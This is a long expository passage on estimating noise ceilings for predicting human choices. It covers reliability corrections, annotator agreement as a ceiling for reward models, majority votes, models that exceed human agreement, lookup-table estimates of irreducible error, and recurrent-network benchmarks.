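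Comparing two populations requires correcting for noise in both. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, divided the correlation between two patterns of behaviour by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. They measured the average error of people, monkeys and neural networks on 200 versions of a task, which was to move a paddle to intercept a ball that disappeared behind a screen. After the correction, two identical systems should score 1, however few trials each completes.

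Two held-out participants had a corrected correlation of 0.95 with a group of 12 other people, and Rajalingham and colleagues used this as the ceiling for the monkeys, which scored 0.89. The correction removes variation between trials but keeps lasting differences between individuals, so the correlation can stay below 1. Some of the 0.05 gap may also come from the equipment, because the held-out participants used a smaller paddle.

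For the gambles, the same correction raises the correlation between the tournament's shares and those of Sifar and Srivastava's participants from 0.81 to about 0.93. The two populations seem to have had similar but not identical preferences, though sampling error could explain the difference.

### Bias in the estimated ceiling

Estimates of a correlation ceiling can be systematically wrong even when the square-root rule is right. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* examines five methods that neuroscientists use and derives formulas for the expected errors of four of them. The researchers checked the formulas on simulated recordings with a known true ceiling and found similar patterns in three real datasets.

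Several of the results apply to choice shares if we treat each problem as a stimulus and each person's answer as a recording. The formulas allow the noise to depend on the signal, which is necessary here because a share is noisiest near 50%. Subtracting the noise variance, as we did for the ceilings above, is accurate for long recordings when every repeat measures the same underlying response. When the repeats come from different people, both this method and the split-half method underestimate the ceiling for predicting those particular people's average. The shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the number of people.

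This is the gap between 0.89 and 0.92 in the previous section. It is a bias if the aim is to predict the same group's choices again, but 0.89 is the right target for a model meant to predict a new sample.

Noise that two measurements share raises the estimated ceiling under every method. For example, participants' memory of their first answers raises a retest correlation just as it raises a repeat rate. Randomly splitting a single session avoids this memory effect, but participants in both halves may still have seen the problems in the same order, and any effect of that order would then look like signal.

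Ceiling estimates are also too high on average when the true shares barely differ between problems. A reliability estimate can then be negative by chance, and analysts set it to zero because it has no real square root. They leave the estimates that are too high unchanged, so the errors no longer cancel. For instance, if the true shares on 60 problems were all equal, no model could have a positive expected correlation with the results, but taking the square root of the retest correlation in this way would give an average ceiling of about 0.15.

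Using more problems reduces this error, and using more people raises the reliability itself. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* mentions that one neuroscience laboratory typically applies the split-half method to hundreds of images with about 50 repeats each. Sifar and Srivastava used fewer problems, only 60, but their reliability is far enough from zero that cutting off negative estimates should have little effect.

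The order of averaging and taking square roots can also affect the ceiling. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes a square root for each random split and averages the results. The brain-recording analysis recommends averaging the corrected reliabilities before taking a single square root, which avoids adding a further bias. It also advises against split halves when the number of repeats is odd.

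Some of its other advice is specific to brain recordings. Slow drifts in a scanner's signal can make neighbouring time points resemble each other, and filtering removes much of this resemblance. Choices on separate problems have no such drift if each person sees the problems in a different random order.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* recommends reporting a model's normalised score as a range. The bottom of the range is the raw correlation, which assumes a ceiling of 1, and the top is the correlation divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. If we treat the estimated ceiling of 0.91 as a lower bound, the winning model's correlation of 0.87 with the first answers to repeated problems would become a range from 0.87 to 0.96.

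## Agreement between annotators as a ceiling for reward models

Developers of language models train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Their datasets usually contain one choice per pair of answers, or a few choices by different people, and the same person rarely judges a pair twice. Developers therefore tend to compare a reward model's accuracy with the rate at which two annotators agree. This agreement rate can be used much like a repeat rate, with a second person's choice in place of the same person's second choice.

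### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models trained on human judgments. A team of about 40 contractors, called labelers, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

The reward model is a language model without its usual final layer, which the researchers changed so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. For each pair, training reduces the loss

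$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ is the reward of the answer the labeler preferred and $r_l$ is the reward of the other. This is the log loss of the logit choice rule with σ = 1, so the difference in rewards is the log odds that a labeler will prefer the first answer. The model isn't told who the labeler is. The best probability it can give is therefore the share of labelers who would prefer that answer.

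Pairs from one ranking are not independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data because each answer appeared in several separate updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this and improved held-out accuracy and log loss. The dependence also affects error bars, because 36 test pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 pairs from different people and prompts.

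### What the agreement rate bounds

Suppose a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer A with probability *p*. For a model given only the prompt and the answers, two such annotators are equivalent to one person who answers twice and chooses A with probability *p* each time. The band derived earlier therefore applies with the agreement rate in place of the repeat rate, so the ceiling is at least the agreement rate.

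InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy. Although these figures nearly match, the models could have been up to 11 points below the ceiling, because an agreement rate of 72.6% is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%.

The ceiling would be at the bottom of this range only if labelers were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. It would be at the top only if 83.6% of labelers preferred the more popular answer on every pair. If the share of labelers preferring the first answer in each pair followed a symmetric beta distribution, a common model for proportions, the ceiling would be about 80%.

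The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups, and tested them on the fifth, where accuracy fell to 69.6%. A perfect model of the labelers would reach at least 72.6%, which suggests that three points or more of the error are reducible. The evidence is not conclusive, because the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors if the reported margins of 0.9 and 1.5 points are standard errors.

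The ceiling also depends on who the annotators are. A separate set of labelers, hired without the screening test that the main team had passed, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 77.3% and 86.9%. The pairs that several people label should be a random sample of the test pairs, for the same reason that repeated problems should be.

### Recent preference data

Agreement rates vary widely between datasets, partly because researchers define agreement differently. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60–75% in other work. At 80% agreement, the ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%.

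*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators choose among four labels for each sample. All three agreed on 39.2% of samples, and exactly two agreed on another 52.5%. The formula uses the pairwise agreement rate. When exactly two annotators agree, one of the three pairs matches, so the rate is 39.2% plus a third of 52.5%, or 56.7%. With four labels, this rate puts the ceiling between 56.7% and 73.8%.

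*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is unusual because the same people judged some pairs twice. In the study, 87 participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to notes about the participant for only one. Ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

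The researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a clear first preference. It was right on 72.8% of them, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the pairs without training and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. Its accuracy is close to the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated their choices, but that repeat rate allows a ceiling of up to 84.6%. The rate comes from only 46 pairs, so with sampling error the ceiling could be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. The repeat rate may also be somewhat too low for estimating the ceiling, because participants who changed from "much better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent even though they had not reversed their choice.

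Leaving out weak preferences, as this study did, raises the ceiling, and so does leaving out ties. *DualEval* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, tested two reward models on prompts for which people had picked a clear winner between two answers. The proprietary model was right on 73.9% of coding pairs and 87.5% of mathematics pairs, compared with 57.3% and 70.8% for the public model.

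Both models may score higher in mathematics because people agree more about mathematical answers, not because the models understand preferences better there. Working backwards from the bound, an accuracy of 87.5% in mathematics is possible only if two people agree on at least 78% of the pairs, while 73.9% in coding requires agreement on only 61%. Both figures have a margin of error, since there were 120 mathematics pairs and 195 coding pairs. The public model's shortfall is easier to interpret because another model scored 17 points higher on the same pairs in both domains, so much of the public model's error was reducible.

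Differences in agreement can also make models look worse than they are on hard comparisons. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human ratings of alternative answers to open-ended questions. Scores from reward models and language models correlated less with the human ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. A perfect model's correlation would fall too, because the true average ratings differ less or the ratings are noisier. The models' drop shows a weakness only if it is larger than the drop in the ceiling.

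### Inconsistent people and people who disagree

Two annotators can disagree because each of them is inconsistent, or because they have different lasting preferences. Their agreement rate doesn't show which. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices cannot distinguish the two. If half of annotators choose A, everyone might be picking at random, the annotators might be split into two equal camps with fixed and opposite preferences, or nobody might have a preference but the interface forces everyone to choose.

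Asking the same people again separates the first two cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with herself, and that the difference is exactly half of a quantity they call persistent disagreement. It also equals twice the variance of the choice probability *p* across people. Repeats can't distinguish people with no preference from people choosing at random, so the interface needs an option to abstain.

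Suppose people repeat 85% of their own choices and agree with each other on 73%. Irreducible squared error is half the rate of mismatches, so it is 0.075 for a predictor that knows both the person and the comparison, and 0.135 for one that knows only the comparison. Personalisation could therefore reduce the error by at most 0.06. This is substantial, because a perfect model without personalisation would reduce the error by only 0.115 compared with always predicting one half.

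The gain in accuracy from personalisation is much less certain. The ceiling is between 85% and 91.8% when the person is known, and between 73% and 83.9% when the person is not known, so personalisation could add between about 1 and 19 percentage points.

A real personalised model would gain less than the maximum, because it has to infer a person's preferences from her other choices. A few comparisons may reveal that she dislikes bullet points, but if she prefers one particular poem for reasons that affect none of her other choices, data on those choices won't help the model predict that preference. If the poem comparison were repeated, her consistent choice would still count as predictable.

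To estimate stable disagreement between people, the rate at which they repeat their own choices and the rate at which they agree with each other must come from the same comparisons. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices, while different people in the InstructGPT data agreed 72.6% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first would give a negative amount of stable disagreement, which is impossible. The participants in the memory study judged answers to their own queries, so there is no between-person rate for those pairs.

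Few preference datasets contain both rates. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that in the most widely used ones, the same person rarely rates the same output again. Two studies of other kinds of judgment come closer:

- *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Ratings by two different annotators were within one point of each other in 78–84% of cases, depending on the kind of similarity. When annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every second rating was within one point of the first. Most of the larger disagreements therefore seem to be stable, although a tolerance of one point hides a lot of small inconsistencies.
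- The retest experiment on described gambles by Sifar and Srivastava also allows an estimate of both rates. The noise variances calculated in the previous section imply that people repeated about 67% of their choices and that two different people agreed on about 56%. The irreducible squared error is then 0.165 with the person known and 0.220 without.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one annotator rated two very similar exchanges. In 19.9% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. These rates can't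 be used directly to calculate a ceiling. The PluriHarms prompts were worded differently, and a model that receives the wording as input could predict some of the differences in ratings.

Removing inconsistent annotators to raise the ceiling can also change the preferences that the model learns. In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could come from the scale, because someone whose ratings are all close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but either way the filtered group no longer represents the original one.

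Stable disagreement can also come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will choose consistently, so their disagreement will look like a lasting difference in preferences when choices are repeated, and a personalised model could learn to predict it. Clearer instructions might remove it.

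A reward model without information about who is choosing can at best learn how common each preference is, and may do worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. This kind of error is reducible even without personalisation, because the share of people who prefer each answer does not depend on the cue.

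### Majority votes

Many datasets combine several annotators' choices into a majority label. This removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling, so the agreement rate between individuals is no longer the right comparison.

Let *s* again be the strength of preference, |2*p* − 1|, this time for the group as a whole. The majority of three annotators picks the more popular answer with probability

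$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3s-s^3}{4}$$

If individuals agree 73% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 83.9% for predicting one individual's choice, and between 73% and 93% for predicting the majority of three. The lower bound is the same for both because it assumes that people are either unanimous or evenly split, and when they are evenly split, the majority is as unpredictable as one person's choice. A model that predicts 80% of majority labels would exceed the agreement rate by seven points but might still be 13 points below its ceiling.

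Majority votes can also help to locate the ceiling for individual choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project at OpenAI, reports that labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. On pairs with enough shared labels, they also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the most common label from three labelers raised this to 77%. If the researchers' choices follow the same probabilities as the labelers', the majority of three should agree with a researcher with probability

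$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3s^2-s^4}{4}$$

on a comparison with strength *s*. The 72% gives the average of *s*², and the 77% then gives the average of *s*⁴. Together, these put the ceiling for predicting one labeler between about 80% and 82%, a much narrower range than the 72% to 83.2% that the agreement rate allows. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the true figure were 76% instead of 77%, the lower end would be about 78%. Still, it suggests that the ceiling for summaries was well above the agreement rate.

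With more annotators per item, researchers can estimate the ceiling from the votes. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people, in ten groups of ten, which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. Everyone in a group saw the same pairs. They estimated a lower bound on the ceiling by predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine, and an upper bound by including the person's own choice in the vote.

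The lower bound tends to be too low because nine people sometimes favour the less popular sentence by chance. The upper bound is too high because the vote includes the answer it is supposed to predict. This table shows the expected size of both errors if the probabilities for each group of problems in the running example were shares of a population instead of one person's probabilities.

| Share choosing A | Majority of the nine others | True ceiling | Majority including the person |
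|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 60% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| Average | 69.6% | 71.3% | 75.5% |

The two bounds are almost equal when people mostly agree, and far apart when they are nearly evenly split. Including the person's own vote makes a coin flip appear 62.3% predictable. The plug-in estimate of entropy is biased for the same reason, since it also scores answers against themselves. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) criticises earlier work on annotator disagreement for ignoring that bias when there are few annotations per item. On average, though, ten raters still give a narrower range than the agreement rate alone, which would give 65.1% to 77.5% here.

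Golan and colleagues tested nine language models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-2. On ordinary pairs of sentences, the models performed about equally well. When the researchers selected pairs on which two models strongly disagreed, six of the nine models fell significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. On pairs of artificial sentences designed to make the models disagree, every model except GPT-2 fell significantly below it.

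That result doesn't show that GPT-2 reached the ceiling, since the lower bound is usually below the ceiling and the test had only ten groups. When Golan and colleagues used all the pairs and a finer score that accounted for people's confidence, GPT-2 was also significantly below the lower bound. A model can therefore appear to match people because the test items are too easy or the score is too coarse.

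*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that when there is a correct answer, a classifier's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth. Preferences have no correct answer, so if 60% of people prefer one response, the other 40% haven't made a mistake. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will still be wrong about them.

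### Models that agree with people more than people agree with each other

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model predicts people's answers better than other people do. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava call this a "negative performance gap" and treat it as a warning sign. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where radiologists agree only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4, yet the reported accuracy of some models exceeds 90%.

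Their argument has a mathematical part. For any two sets of yes-or-no labels, the rate of disagreement *d* satisfies

$$d = 2\,(n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01})\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}-1\right)$$

where $n_{11}$ and $n_{00}$ are the shares of cases that both sets label positive and negative, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are the shares on which they differ. Sifar and Srivastava argue that the first bracket can't be very small in a useful dataset, so a low kappa between annotators must limit how few errors any classifier can make.

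The equation is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because the kappa and the disagreement rate *d* have to come from the same two sets of labels. If the kappa is between two radiologists, *d* is the rate at which they disagree. A model's errors depend on its own kappa with a radiologist, which can be higher than the kappa between the two radiologists.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In the simplest simulation, two annotators label each case at random, with a probability given by a logistic function of a single feature. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 new cases that both had labelled. Over 100 runs, the model's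 kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. Its F1 score, which balances missed positives against false ones, was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators.

The true probabilities in this simulation are known, so its ceiling can be calculated. Two annotators should agree on 58.7% of cases, and a perfect model should be right on 67.5%, a kappa of 0.35. The logistic regression nearly reached this ceiling, while the annotators, whose labels were both noisy, were far below it. Because the two simulated annotators are identical, the result also applies to one person labeling everything twice.

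To make the simulation harder for the model, Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, made them more consistent, and let them use a second feature that the model couldn't see. They also tried models that chose their labels at random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped it, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The hidden feature reduced the model's performance the most, and when that feature was important enough, the model could fall below the agreement rate. This may explain why researchers took agreement for a ceiling when models were weaker.

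Treating the agreement rate between annotators as a ceiling can lead researchers to replace datasets too early. According to Richie and colleagues, new annotations were collected for SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarities, partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older datasets. Those older datasets might still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

Richie and colleagues are therefore right on the main point, that it isn't suspicious for a model to exceed the agreement rate. But the upper end of the band does limit a model's expected accuracy on labels from individual annotators, and Sifar and Srivastava's warning applies to models that exceed that limit. If half of the X-rays are labelled as pneumonia, a kappa of 0.4 means that radiologists agree on 70% of them, and no model could be expected to match one radiologist's labels more than 81.6% of the time. An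 accuracy above 90% would need an explanation, such as test labels from a panel or leaked test data. If only a tenth are labelled as pneumonia, the same kappa means agreement on 89.2%, and the limit rises to 94.3%, so an accuracy above 90% would be possible.

When both answers are equally common, a model's expected kappa with an annotator is at most the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other. For one comparison of texts, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. A perfect predictor could have reached about 0.41, so GPT-4 was only about halfway to the limit even though it exceeded human agreement. *TaP* reports agreement of up to 90.3% between people and language models, slightly above the 88.7% limit that corresponds to 80% human agreement. But 90.3% is the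 highest of several comparisons, and the limit applies to the average over annotators.

Sifar and Srivastava's data on gambles are close to the limit. Their participants' kappa with their own earlier choices was 0.25, which would limit a model's kappa to about 0.50. The baseline model had kappas of 0.43 and 0.51 with the choices from the two stages of the tournament. The second is slightly above the limit, but the tournament choices came from different people, who may have been more consistent. The model's kappa with the choices of Sifar and Srivastava's participants was only 0.23.

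Another objection is that a model that agrees too well with people must describe them poorly, because its answers vary less than theirs. This is a fair criticism of a model that outputs only a choice, but a reward model outputs a probability, so a researcher can sample varied answers from it, as with simulated survey respondents.

Overfitting is a more serious worry. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. Developers who repeatedly use the same test set to choose between models can also end up selecting models that fit its noise, as in the gamble tournaments. Testing the models against new labels for the same items would reveal this.

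## Estimating the ceiling with lookup tables and flexible predictors

Repeat rates and agreement rates give a ceiling without a predictive model. An analyst can also estimate the ceiling by building the best predictor the data allow and testing it on held-out choices. When many people answer the same few problems, that predictor can be a lookup table, which stores one prediction for each distinct problem. If situations rarely repeat, the analyst needs a predictor that can generalise, such as a neural network, which may not reach the ceiling.

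### Building a lookup table

Suppose 200 people have each answered the same 50 problems. The analyst randomly divides their 10,000 responses into ten equal groups, called folds, sets one fold aside, and fills in the table from the other nine. Each problem's entry is the average response if the score is squared error, or the most common response if the score is accuracy. The analyst scores the table on the fold set aside, repeats the process for each of the other folds, and averages the ten results. This procedure is called tenfold cross-validation. Fudenberg and colleagues use it for the table, the theory, and the naive baseline.

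A lookup table can represent any relation between problems and responses, so with unlimited data its error equals the irreducible error. With limited data its error is higher, because each entry is only an estimate. If a problem has choice probability *p* and the table stores the average of *n* independent responses, its expected squared error on a new response is

$$p(1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

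In the running example, where the irreducible error is 0.174, a lookup table built from ten answers to each kind of problem has an expected error of 0.192. With a hundred answers, it is 0.176. With one answer, the table predicts that same answer every time, so its expected error is the rate at which two answers differ, which is twice the irreducible error. The repeat-rate method therefore amounts to using a one-answer table and halving its error to correct for the table's size.

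### Completeness in three kinds of experiment

With the lookup table's error as the estimate of the irreducible error, the formula for completeness is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

In the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, the equal-weight model had an error of 0.125 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for always predicting one half. In the first case, all of the model's error is irreducible, so its completeness is 100%. In the second, an error of 0.045 is attainable, so its completeness is 0.125/0.205, or 61%. A lookup table with four entries would distinguish the two cases.

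Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness for theories of three kinds of behaviour:

- **Lottery valuations.** 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount that they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries, giving 8,906 valuations. The theory was cumulative prospect theory with four free parameters.
- **Games.** The data were 23,137 first moves in 486 games, in each of which a player picks one of three actions. The theory, a cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players act at random, others choose the best response to random play, and more sophisticated players respond to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones.
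- **Imitated coin flips.** 471 people wrote 21,975 strings of eight flips, trying to make them look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, using a theory by Rabin and Vayanos in which people expect heads and tails to balance out.

The errors below are squared errors for the lotteries and coin flips, and shares of wrong predictions for the games. The three sets of games overlap.

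| Data | Baseline | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery valuations | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no dominated action | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games in which cooperation would pay much more | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with a clear best response to random play | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitated coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

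Nearly all of prospect theory's error is irreducible for a model given only the prizes and probabilities. The choice of baseline matters little here, since completeness never fell below 89% when the researchers replaced expected value with thousands of randomly chosen alternatives. The coin-flip theory reduces an error of 0.25 by only 0.0008, but no predictor could have removed more than a small part of that error.

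The choice of participants matters more for the coin flips. The researchers excluded 167 people who repeated some string more than five times. In a check that kept everyone but used only each person's first 25 strings, the table's error fell to 0.2326 and the theory's completeness fell to 5%. This is probably because a table can easily predict repetitive strings, while the theory describes only people who are trying to imitate a coin.

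Another check scored the coin-flip predictions by the share of wrong guesses and reported 23% for the lookup table. That figure is incompatible with the table's squared error. If the irreducible squared error is anywhere near 0.244, the upper end of the accuracy band is below 60%, so even the best possible predictor would be wrong on more than 40% of flips. The completeness figures of 9% and 19% reported with this score are therefore unreliable.

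### Checking that the table has enough data

An analyst can check whether a table has converged by rebuilding it from larger and larger random subsets of the data and seeing whether its error stops falling. Fudenberg and colleagues did this with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the data, a thousand times for each size. For the lotteries, the error was 69.47 with 10% of the data, 65.68 with 50% and 65.58 with all of it, so the table had nearly converged.

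In the coin-flip data, there are 128 possible sequences of seven flips, and each training set contains nine tenths of the strings. With an irreducible error of 0.2425, the formula above closely reproduces the curve of reported errors.

| Share of the strings used | Reported error | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2592 | 0.2582 |
| 20% | 0.2504 | 0.2504 |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 0.2457 |
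| 100% | 0.2441 | 0.2441 |

The table's error is only 0.0016 above the irreducible error of 0.2425, but the table improves on the baseline by just 0.0059. Using the irreducible error as the ceiling instead of the table's error raises the possible improvement to 0.0075 and lowers the theory's completeness from 14% to about 11%. When choices are close to random, a table can appear to have converged and still noticeably overstate completeness.

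For the games, the error had not levelled off. In the set with no dominated action, it fell from 0.4191 with a tenth of the data to 0.4100 with all of it, and adding the last tenth reduced it by as much as adding the second. Each game had only about 50 observations, so the table probably still predicted the wrong action in some close cases. This should affect the results only modestly, since a further fall of 0.01 in the error would lower the theory's completeness by less than three percentage points.

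As another check, the researchers compared the table with bagged decision trees, a method that averages many simple predictors and usually works better with small samples. The table was more accurate in every case, though only slightly for lotteries and coin flips. In the three sets of games, the trees had errors of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.29, compared with 0.41, 0.34 and 0.27 for the table.

A flexible predictor that falls short of the ceiling makes every theory seem more complete than it is. If no table had been available and the trees had served as the ceiling, the cognitive hierarchy model would have seemed about 81% complete in the first set of games instead of 68%. In the third set it would have exceeded 100%, because its error of 0.28 is lower than that of the trees.

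Flexible predictors can also nearly match the table, as Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) found in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, an earlier analysis of the same coin flips. They gave standard learning algorithms features taken from previous research. The result suggests that researchers already knew roughly which features mattered but had not combined them well. When Kleinberg and colleagues used the table, built from eight-flip strings of heads and tails, to predict strings with other symbols and lengths, existing theories still achieved at most 22% of its improvement.

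Smaller tables can show which information helps predict choices. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the full table's improvement, and one that used only the last four flips achieved 36%. Sampling noise reduces the full table's improvement but hardly affects the small tables, because they have so few entries. Correcting for this lowers the shares to about 49% and 32%.

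### Complete for the group but not for its members

A pooled table stores one prediction per problem for everyone, so stable differences between people count as irreducible error. If half of people always value a lottery at £10 and the other half always value it at £20, a theory that predicts £15 is fully complete even though it is wrong about every person.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested a simple way to include such differences. They sorted 100 people into three groups with similar valuations of five lotteries. They then assigned 71 other people to these groups based on their valuations of the same five lotteries, and predicted their valuations of the remaining 45. A table with separate entries for each group had an error of 55.45, compared with 65.58 for the pooled table. Prospect theory with separate parameters for each group had an error of 57.14, which made it 96% complete.

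Measured against the grouped table, the original version of prospect theory, with one set of parameters for everyone, is about 73% complete instead of 92%. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different people and lotteries, and the two tables had standard errors of 6 and 3. Three groups based on five answers also capture individual tastes only crudely, so the 96% shows that prospect theory describes the average member of each group well. A predictor with more information about each person could lower the irreducible error further.

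### Theories that could fit almost anything

A lookup table is 100% complete by construction, but it doesn't explain why people choose as they do. High completeness can therefore mean either that a theory captures the structure in behaviour or only that it is flexible enough to fit any data.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, separate these explanations with a measure called restrictiveness. They randomly generated 1,000 sets of valuations in which each valuation lay between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery that was better than another in some respect and worse in none had a higher value. They fitted the theory to each set and divided its average error by that of the baseline. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can fit any such data perfectly, and a restrictiveness of 1 means it fits them no better than the baseline does.

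On 25 lotteries from the Zurich experiment, a three-parameter version of prospect theory was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. It would have fitted most artificial data well too, so its success on the real data is weaker evidence that people choose in the way it describes. Disappointment aversion was more restrictive, at 0.47, meaning that it fitted artificial data less well, but it was only 27% complete on the real data.

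The number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility. Two models of play in games had nearly the same restrictiveness, although one had twice as many parameters. Within prospect theory, the parameter for the curvature of the probability weights improved completeness a lot relative to the flexibility it added, while the parameter that raises or lowers all the weights mostly added flexibility. Restrictiveness matters most to an analyst who wants a theory to carry over to new settings, since a flexible model may fit well because it captures details specific to one dataset.

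### When no history repeats

In a learning task, each choice depends on what happened before, so the "problem" includes the person's whole history. A lookup table becomes useless after a few trials because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. If each trial involves a choice between two options, one of two intermediate events, and a reward or no reward, it can unfold in eight ways. After ten trials there are more than a billion possible histories, and hardly any two people will share one.

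Song, Niv and Cai (2021), in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Understand Human Reward Learning*, conclude that the ceiling on likelihood is practically impossible to estimate directly in such tasks. They propose training a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one trial to the next, and using its held-out score as a benchmark.

The network's score is achievable, so apart from sampling error it is a lower bound on the ceiling. If the network predicts better than a theory, the theory has reducible error. If they score the same, the theory may be at the ceiling, or both may have missed the same structure. Completeness calculated from the network's score is an upper bound, as with the decision trees.

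Song and colleagues had 102 people learn which combinations of colour, shape and pattern earned rewards, with 64 possible choices on each trial. The best existing cognitive model gave the actual choice an average probability of 0.22, and the network raised this by about 0.04, a difference of about 0.17 nats per choice in log loss. The cognitive model therefore achieves at most 94% of the possible improvement over random guessing.

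The network did not reach the ceiling either. It predicted the first choice of each game worse than the cognitive model did, because it used the same parameters for everyone while the cognitive model had separate parameters for each participant. Giving the network a code for each participant improved its predictions, mostly in the first two trials of a game, when it had little other information about who was playing.

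### Recurrent networks on a two-stage learning task

Ger and colleagues tested how well this approach distinguishes noise from a wrong theory. In their task, a participant first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, but 30% of the time it leads to the other option's stage. In the second stage, the participant picks again and may win a reward, with chances that drift over time.

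The researchers began by simulating 100 players of each of three types, so they knew the players' true choice probabilities. Hybrid players combined planning with simple learning from reward, habitual players tended to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, and the third type chose at random with a bias that alternated between trials. For each player, the researchers trained a small network on one block of 200 trials, used a second block to decide when to stop training, and tested the network on a third.

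For all three types, the network predicted better than anything except the model that had generated the choices. The researchers then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of the three models and wanted to identify the players that model described wrongly. Comparing the model's score with the network's correctly classified 86% of players, but only 70% when a logistic regression replaced the network. However, the researchers had trained the network on 200 other simulated players of the same three types. With real people, nobody can be sure that the training data contain every strategy in the test data.

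They also proposed using the length of training to measure noise. A network that trains for too long starts to memorise noise, so training should stop earlier when there is less structure to learn. Among the simulated players, the best number of passes through the data fell as noise increased, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. This measure of noise is relative and does not convert directly into a ceiling.

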